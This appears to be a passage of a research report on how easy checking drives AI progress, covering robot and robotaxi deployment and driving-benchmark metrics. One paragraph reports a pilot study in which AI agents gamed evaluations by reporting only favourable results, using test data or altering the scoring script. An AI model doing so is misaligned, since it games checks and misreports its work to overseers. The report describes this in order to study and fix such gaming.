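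Yao thinks more automatic tests aren't enough, because benchmarks differ from real work. They usually let an agent work alone from start to finish, whereas a customer-service worker talks to the customer throughout. They also treat tasks as independent, whereas an engineer gets better at repairing a program after working on it for months. Some of what makes a task easy to check also makes it unlike the job. Wei expects AI to be much better at verifiable tasks than at others, but Yao argues that these may not be the tasks people most need done.

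Yao's history also shows that graders aren't enough. OpenAI built Gym, a collection of games and similar environments with automatic scores, and then tried to turn websites and computer programs into games as well. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and to control a robot hand, but they were far from being able to use computers generally, and skill in one environment didn't carry over to another. Yao thinks these agents lacked the general knowledge that language pretraining later supplied. But Yao's own agent for text-based games, which was built on a pretrained language model, still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and couldn't carry the skill over to new ones. Yao thinks the remaining gap closed when agents also learned to reason in words before acting.

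### The record in 2026

Formal mathematics, in which a program can check every step of a proof, advanced very quickly in 2026, from competition problems to open research questions. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2026 Stanford AI Index concluded that leading models match or exceed people in competition mathematics. Wei's law predicts this rapid progress, because a proof checker is fast and reliable and can run on thousands of attempts at once. But mathematics also needs no equipment beyond a computer, and its textbooks and papers provide plenty of material for pretraining, so it is unclear from this field alone which advantage mattered most.

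Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, counted 55 cases in 22 fields in which an AI system improves itself using feedback on its own results. They rated how people check practical work in each field, from 1 for automatic tests and exact answers to 5 for expert judgement with no settled right answer. Of the 55 cases, 53 were in fields rated 1 to 3. Cases tended to be fewer where checking was harder (rank correlation −0.75).

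Tan and colleagues tested whether this pattern arises because models know less about fields such as law or history. After they accounted for how well models answer exam questions in each field, the link with checking remained strong, at −0.67 across the 17 fields with suitable data. In economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, models scored between 67.8% and 80.8% on such questions, about as well as in some fields where self-improvement has worked. Yet the count includes only one case from these five fields, a narrow one in law.

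This is good evidence that developers build training loops where checking is easy. It doesn't show how fast each field improves, because the researchers counted projects rather than measuring gains. They also assigned the ratings themselves and didn't adjust for money or commercial interest.

In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents received scientific prediction tasks, such as estimating forest carbon or finding binding sites on proteins, along with the published code and data and a score to improve. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of four agents beat the best published result within 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average. Nearly all the gains came from routine engineering, such as tuning the training settings, and few from ideas about the science.

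Those results depended on extensive work on the tests. In a pilot study with the original materials, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported only a favourable part of the results, used the test data or changed the scoring script. Zhong and colleagues then repaired the data splits, hid the test data and gave the scoring and auditing to separate agents. After these changes, the auditors flagged no cheating. The pilot used different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but its agents had exploited the weaknesses that these changes fixed.

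Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents written guidance on finding research ideas and managing experiments, without changing the repaired tests. Claude Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. Better methods can therefore bring large gains even when the task and grader stay the same, as the rival view predicts.

### Does the training carry over?

If training on checkable tasks also improved performance on all other tasks, a shortage of graders for those tasks would matter much less. Yin and colleagues tested this with copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. Some copies were trained on mathematics, with an exact check of the answer, and others on open-ended conversation, with replies scored by a reward model trained on people's preferences.

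| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice in mathematics carried over to programming, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and to some extent to conversation. This supports the hope that checkable tasks bring broad benefits. But practice in conversation carried over to mathematics just as well. It nearly matched practice with the exact check on mathematics, without using any reference answers, and did far better on conversation. The exact check kept a modest lead only on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% against 11.7%.

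Reward models complicate the usual contrast between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the difficulty of checking as a strict bottleneck on training in subjective fields. A reward model loosens that bottleneck because people supply a large set of judgements once, and the model learns from them to score millions of new attempts. This resembles Wei's advice to prepare an answer key, except that the key is a statistical estimate of people's taste.

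The experiment is limited by its models, which are tiny by 2026 standards, and by its use of another language model to judge the conversations. The reward model and the judge may favor the same answers even when users wouldn't, though the advantage remained after a correction for length and formatting. It is also unclear how much a reward model would help in medicine or law, where a pleasing answer can be wrong.

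### Other explanations

Checkable tasks may simply be easier, or have more training data and funding. Comparing different kinds of work within one field removes some of these differences. *Vibe Coding* does this for programming and concludes that verifiability, not difficulty, separates strong results from weak ones. Systems are less dependable at writing accurate documentation or designing interfaces that match the designer's intent, and errors in such work often go unnoticed. Because all of this is software work, funding and public data probably differ less than they do between, say, programming and law. However, there is less evidence on the unchecked work because it is hard to check.

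Pretraining is a more serious problem for the claim that progress needs a specified task. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, without deciding in advance whether it will write programs or answer legal questions. Yao regards the knowledge models gain this way as the most important part of the recipe. Yin and colleagues' results lend some support to this view. If practice in conversation improves a model's mathematics about as much as practice in mathematics does, the model probably had much of its mathematical ability already.

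Pretraining does have an automatic score, however. The text itself supplies the correct next word, so a program can easily measure a model's error on billions of examples. Researchers have found that this error falls predictably with more data, larger models and more computing power. Pretraining therefore shows that developers can make large advances without specifying the tasks they eventually care about, but not that they can do so without an easy way to measure progress.

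The rival views can both be right at different stages of the same task. While a model never succeeds, a better grader helps little, and progress has to come from more pretraining, demonstrations or easier practice tasks. Once the model succeeds occasionally, a grader that can pick out the successes with little effort becomes much more useful. Some robot tasks have reached that stage, since π0.5 completes 38% of Yang and colleagues' simulated tasks when it has full instructions. But simulators get friction and contact partly wrong, and trials with real robots are slow and expensive, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out. Robots therefore can't yet practise real housework, and have their work checked, on anything like the scale possible for code.

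## Robots and driverless cars at work in bounded settings

The robots and driverless cars that already serve paying customers mostly work where someone has limited what they can encounter. A warehouse can keep people out of a robot's way, and a robotaxi company can choose its streets. If a lack of precisely specified tasks holds agents back, we would expect them to be deployed first in such places, but there are other reasons to expect the same pattern.

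### Fourteen robot tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how well robots could do 14 tasks as of February 2026. They chose economically important tasks that use skills needed elsewhere and had enough public evidence to judge. For each task, they assessed the best-performing robot's reliability, speed, cost and transfer (success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data). They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which excluded most robots now in factories.

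Their scale has five levels:

- *Early research*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in the lab*: robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints.
- *Validated in the lab*: robots have shown most of the skills in a controlled setting, with reasonable reliability.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in real use, within a small area or scope.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value.

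| Task | Level | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Inspecting and surveying underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | No comparison |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, but no figure | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% | 4 times slower than a person |
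| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 5 to 10 times slower, or more |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, no figure |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on four rigid connectors in the open | 27 seconds per connector |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower |
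| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole task | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No robot does the whole task | No comparison |

Of the remaining four tasks, carrying a person through a large building is at the pilot stage, watering plants and taking out the trash can be done only with significant limits, and cooking simple meals is in early research.

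The quality of this evidence varies. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, the underwater figure is inferred from years of commercial use, and the package-sorting figure comes from a one-hour unedited video by the company Figure. Rivière and Denain had few controlled trials to draw on, so the levels are more informative than the percentages.

The ratings also depend on how broadly each task is defined, so a task can be rated as still in the lab even though companies already use robots for a narrow version of it. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Cable insertion still gets a low rating, because the rated task is to connect three kinds of cable inside a cramped computer case so that the machine boots. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial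 clients in three months, and 99% of them were acceptable. Laundry folding is still rated as a laboratory skill, because a household's laundry also includes sweaters, trousers and sheets.

### Why transfer is the bottleneck

Rivière and Denain see transfer as the main obstacle to moving robots from demonstration to deployment. They use the word more narrowly than Agrawal, whose argument is about getting human knowledge into robots. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers tuned for one task in one setting. That can be enough in a warehouse, where the operator can arrange the space around the robot and keep it that way. A household keeps changing, so a robot there needs to handle changes such as new pans without being retrained.

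Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but their slowness matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day, or fold the laundry while its owner is out.

The Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, shows that developers can quickly train robots to do a named task without the skill transferring. Their creator told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that turning a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of touch. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's Olympic tasks at about 52%. They also noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks.

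There are signs that robots can do simpler chores in homes they were not trained in. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5, which learned from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. Figure's later trials in unfamiliar homes also suggest this ability. Robot benchmark scores are weak evidence of it when the tests reuse the training scenes.

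### The operating domain of a robotaxi

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, runs the best-documented robotaxi service. Its cars drive without human supervision, but only within a stated operating domain, which the company expands by adding cities, types of road and weather conditions.

In a new city, the cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then with no one behind the wheel and only employees as passengers, and then with the public. In Houston, Waymo opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden. By November it served 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The service area within a city also changes. That month Waymo added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to its 210-square-mile Los Angeles area but still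 offered no rides to the main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

Weather also limits driverless cars. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still preparing them for snow.

Freeways have been the hardest setting for driverless cars to expand into. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, and started again in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It also recalled about 4,500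 vehicles because 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Three of the 11 entered closed lanes three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating domain to avoid closures, as Infobae reported in *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

An operating domain bounds a driverless car's task only if the company or the car can tell when the car is about to leave it. A company can exclude freeways by drawing a line on a map, but excluding freeway lanes closed for roadworks is much harder, because a crew can put out cones overnight and the car then has to recognise them. Floods cause the same difficulty. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

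### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
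| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures require more work than Waymo's own. The company builds them in four steps, using a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a journal article on its first 56.7 million driverless miles:

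1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
3. It raises the human injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
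4. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

The human baseline varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Correcting for unreported crashes has a smaller effect. Without the correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

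Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet adjust for the time of day and that its figures don't cover snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car may be old and its driver distracted, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but a weaker one to the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries. The baseline covers only surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safe on freeways.

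The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that driverless-car companies had sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes.

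The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depended on Waymo volunteering its driverless mileage, which companies don't have to report. Its competitors don't volunteer theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

Raw crash counts are much less useful. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but the fleet was growing, and the company reported fewer crashes per mile each year. About 80% of the Waymo crashes in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

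### Why deaths are hard to measure

People care most about comparing deaths, which are rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They started from an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

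Let $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver, the probability that it would cover $n$ miles without a death would be

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, testers need a run so long that a car with the human death rate would complete it without a death only 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

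$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the distance to 291 million miles. The change is sensible because one crash can kill several people, but it makes little difference to the distance.

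A safe car could also fail this test by bad luck. Even a car with a fifth of human drivers' death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles. Demonstrating a clear improvement over human drivers would take even more miles, up to hundreds of billions by Kalra and Paddock's estimates.

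At about two million miles a week, Waymo's cars passed 275 million driverless miles soon after June 2026, but that doesn't settle the question. The threshold applies only to a record without deaths. It is also based on the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads. Finally, it assumes that the system stays the same, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

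Injuries are far easier to measure than deaths because they are more common. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would give the same 95% confidence. Waymo and IIHS can therefore draw firm conclusions about injuries, but people have to infer the effect on deaths. The inference is plausible on city streets, where Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. It would be weaker on freeways, where higher speeds change how often a crash kills. Companies can practice handling rare dangers in simulation, though simulated driving scores also have weaknesses.

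### California's disengagement reports

Before robotaxis had driven far enough for crash comparisons, people often used California's disengagement reports to rank the companies. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives miles per disengagement, a simple score that appears to measure progress.

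The number of disengagements depended on the test drivers' judgement as well as on the car. Drivers had to decide within moments whether to take over, and the count included precautionary takeovers. A company could therefore improve its score by asking drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the testing more dangerous.

Routes also affected the score. Waymo (2023) warned that comparisons between driverless systems must account for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and hours of operation. In a hypothetical case, company B's cars need half as many takeovers as company A's on every type of road, but B could still have the higher overall takeover rate because it tests mostly downtown.

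| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 18 (one per 10,000 miles) | 1 (one per 20,000 miles) |
| Downtown miles | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Downtown disengagements | 20 (one per 1,000 miles) | 90 (one per 2,000 miles) |
| Overall | One per 5,263 miles | One per 2,198 miles |

Company A's overall score is more than twice as good, although its cars perform worse everywhere. A company that moved its testing from the suburbs to downtown would appear to get worse just as it took on a harder task. The mean time between failures, which METR accepts as a measure for self-driving, has the same weakness unless someone specifies what counts as a failure and which roads are included.

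In February 2026 the California DMV (2026) published disengagement reports covering more than 9 million test miles. It has since stopped requiring these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they must also disclose hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, though the duties vary with the type of permit, according to Inside Global Tech.

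The new measure removes routine takeovers from the count, but someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. For example, a car that misreads a row of cones may be working as its engineers built it. Other parts of the rules may catch such errors, since police can now issue notices for apparent traffic violations and the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour.

### What the order of deployment can show

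Bounded tasks differ from open-ended ones in more than how precisely they are specified. Rivière and Denain attribute navigation's lead over manipulation mainly to physics. An error of 10 centimetres is harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

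Failures also often have less serious consequences in bounded settings. When Vulcan, Amazon's picking robot, can't handle an item, it calls for a person, and it works in an area without people. In cooking, by contrast, a mistake in timing can ruin the meal. But milder consequences can't be the whole explanation, because robotaxis reached the public even though their failures can kill.

Weak demand is a poor explanation for why robots lag in homes. Warehouses do offer robot makers a market of $10 billion to $15 billion a year, with large customers who repeat the same work all day. But robot vacuums and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market, and Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability would open another large one.

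Furniture assembly fits poorly with the view that task specification sets the pace of progress. A flat-pack table comes with step-by-step drawings, and anyone can check whether it stands up. Connecting a computer's cables has an even clearer test, since the computer either works or doesn't. Yet both rank below laundry folding, which is judged only by whether an average person would find the result satisfactory. An exact goal has not been enough to get these tasks done. The deployed manipulation tasks instead have a narrow range of starting conditions. That range is a different part of the specification, and narrowing it also makes the work itself easier.

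Comparing different uses of one system removes some of these confounders. DYNA's robots fold towels commercially but not a household's mixed laundry, and Waymo's cars carry passengers on city streets but not yet on freeways. In both cases, narrowing the domain made deployment possible without a better machine. However, towels are easier to fold than sweaters, and mistakes on freeways happen at higher speeds, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the specification.

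## Driving benchmarks that leave out the consequences of driving

A company with a fleet can count crashes per million miles, but a research group with a new driving model has to test it on recordings or in a simulator. These tests usually examine the planner, the part that turns camera images and other sensor data into a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. In an open-loop evaluation, researchers compare that path with recorded data, and the planner's choices never change what happens next. In a closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives the car, in simulation or on a road, so its choices affect the situations it faces next.

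Open-loop tests are popular because they are fast, repeatable and cheap to run. But on the most widely used one, a program that used no sensor data about the road scored as well as the leading planners.

### Scoring a path that nobody drives

That test uses nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, describe the procedure. At some moment in a recording, the planner receives the sensor data and a command (turn left, go straight or turn right), and predicts where the car will be at points over the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance between the predicted points $\hat{p}_k$ and the places $p_k$ where the human driver actually went:

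$$\text{path error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k \rVert$$

A second score, the collision rate, measures how often a car-sized box placed at each predicted point would overlap another road user's recorded position. The test then moves to another moment in the recording, where the car is wherever the human drove it.

Path error penalises any departure from the human driver's path, even a safe one. Suppose the human drove around a parked van at 10 metres per second, while the planner would have braked to a stop over three seconds to let an oncoming car through. Both choices are safe, but the planner ends up 15 metres from the recorded position and scores terribly. A path half a metre from the human's could scrape the van and still score well. Two paths equally distant from the human's can also differ in driving style. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training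 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that one may be smooth while the other brakes and accelerates for no reason.

Other road users don't react either. If the planner cuts in front of a car, that car keeps following its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

### How small errors grow

Most planners learn by imitating good drivers, so their training data contains few examples of recovering from mistakes. If such a planner steers slightly wide, the next camera image shows the car too close to the kerb. The planner has rarely seen that view, which makes another error more likely. Open-loop scoring hides this problem because every new image comes from the human's recorded drive.

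Ross and Bagnell put an upper limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose the planner chooses a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step, and each bad step costs at most 1. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the expected extra cost over $T$ steps is then at most on the order of

$$\min\{T,\ eT^2\}$$

The planner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $e$. In the worst case the car never gets back on track, so one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about $T \times e \times T = eT^2$.

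For example, take a planner that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong.

| Length of drive | Steps | Expected bad steps if the car recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | $eT^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 40 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 15 seconds | 150 | 0.15 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| 60 seconds | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

A one-minute drive is 15 times as long as a four-second drive, but without recovery its expected damage is more than 180 times as large. An open-loop test would give both drives the same error rate of one wrong decision in a thousand.

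Real cars can often steer back to the middle of the lane, so the worst case is too pessimistic for most driving. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that no learning method can beat the quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) obtains a better guarantee when the learner knows how its actions change its surroundings. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a practical remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the learner trains again on those examples. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game. The growth of errors therefore depends heavily on how well a planner recovers, which path error does not measure.

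### Planners that never looked at the road

In 2023 Zhai and colleagues gave a small neural network 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and driving command. It received no camera images or other information about the road. Its average path error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading planners that used cameras. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

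The recent path was a questionable input because a human had driven it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it, compared the planners again, and added a measure of how often the predicted path crossed the edge of the road. All the planners in this table received the car's own speed or motion.

| Planner | Average path error | Collision rate | Crossed the road edge |
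|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

When Li and colleagues blanked the camera images given to the driving model VAD, its error rose by only 9 centimetres, although it could no longer detect any objects. When they instead set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its average error rose to 208 metres. VAD was mostly extending the car's current motion, which works well on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data is straight driving.

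The road-edge measure picked up a difference that the older scores had missed, as well as a side effect of optimizing for the collision rate. UniAD's optional last step, which adjusts its path to avoid collisions, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge scored planners both on matching recorded drives (open-loop) and on driving in simulation (closed-loop). In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that these goals conflict. Their best open-loop results came from a planner that used only the centre line of its lane and ignored other cars and the rest of the map. They won the challenge with a very simple planner that handled the two goals separately.

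Researchers have largely accepted these criticisms. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes path error alone as limited evidence of safe driving. Newer benchmarks score what happens when a car follows the planner's path.

### NAVSIM and its PDM Score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between recordings and full simulation. The planner sees real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simulator then moves a model of the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score depends on what happens, not on how closely the path resembles the human's. Five sub-scores, each from 0 to 1, make up the PDM Score of a scene:

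$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ is the car's progress along its route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely achieve.
- $TTC$ is 0 if the car would hit something within a set time by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
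- $C$ measures comfort, based on limits for acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

Suppose a car is waiting at a junction to turn left. The planner proposes a smooth turn that covers 80% of the achievable distance and keeps clear of everyone. The score is $1 \times 1 \times (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92$. If the car passes too close in front of a van, $TTC$ falls to 0 and the score falls to 0.50. If a wheel crosses the kerb, the score is 0. A car that stays where it is gets $(0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.58$, which is more than the car that turns too close to the van.

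The benchmark averages the scores of thousands of scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting average sub-scores into the formula instead, because the multiplication has to happen within each scene. This error would lower the PDM Score of a small network without cameras from 65.6 to 55.8.

NAVSIM also discards easy scenes. Before this filtering, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. After it, the car scored 22% and the human drivers 95%. On the main test set, planners with cameras scored 83 to 84, well above the network without them. TransFuser matched PARA-Drive, although it trained on one graphics processor for a day and PARA-Drive trained on 80 for three days.

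*NAVSIM* tested whether the PDM Score predicts closed-loop results for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, each of which drove for 15 seconds in the nuPlan simulator. The PDM Score matched the closed-loop ranking better than the older distance-based score did for every type of planner. The match was closer when the closed-loop drives lasted only four seconds, as expected if errors build up over time. Letting the other cars react made little difference. In this simulator at least, the test's short length seems to have been a bigger weakness than the passive traffic, although the reacting cars followed a simple rule and may have been easier to handle than human drivers.

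NAVSIM's original score ignores traffic lights, stop signs and collisions from behind. It is also close to saturation, where leading systems score too high for the benchmark to separate them. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its planner, DrivoR, against 94.8 for the human drivers. These nearly equal scores came from noticeably different driving. The humans caused no collisions and never left the road, while DrivoR scored 99.1 and 99.2 on those two counts and made up the loss with more progress, 91.6 against 87.5.

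### Bench2Drive and its Driving Score

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, a driving simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves and lets other road users react. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, built 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each contains one difficulty, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. There are 44 kinds of difficulty, with five routes for each. The Driving Score is

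$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_{i,j}$$

The score for route $i$ starts at $RC_i$, the percentage of the route that the car completes, and each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty $p_{i,j}$. The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route without an infraction scores 90. If it runs one red light, it scores $90 \times 0.70 = 63$, and if it then hits another car, the score falls to $63 \times 0.60 = 37.8$. A separate success rate counts only the routes the car finishes in time and without an infraction.

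Because the penalties multiply, the length of a route affects the score as much as the driving does. A planner that runs one red light per kilometre and otherwise drives perfectly scores 70 on ten one-kilometre routes but 2.8 on one ten-kilometre route. An earlier CARLA benchmark used routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, and its entrants scored less than 10 out of 100. Jia and colleagues chose short routes partly to avoid this.

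Jia and colleagues also tested Zhai and colleagues' network, which had a Driving Score of 9.14 and completed no route successfully. Its path error was also large on Bench2Drive's own recordings, which contain more turns than nuScenes: 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 for UniAD and 0.91 for VAD. The network's good results on nuScenes were therefore largely due to easy recordings, rather than to open-loop scoring itself. Even on the harder recordings, though, UniAD had a smaller path error than VAD but a slightly lower Driving Score, 37.72 against 39.42. Jia and colleagues conclude that a very large path error indicates a problem, but that a small one is little help in judging which planner is better.

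### Comparing the two kinds of score

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (May 2026) collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. They compared the two sets of scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Driving Score across seven planners. If path error predicted driving well, the correlation would be close to −1, because smaller errors would go with higher scores. With only seven planners, a correlation this large could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.43$). The seven pairs of values they print give a correlation of −0.14 instead, which makes path error look even less useful.

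The PDM Score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners ($p = 0.002$).

| Planner | PDM Score | Progress sub-score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
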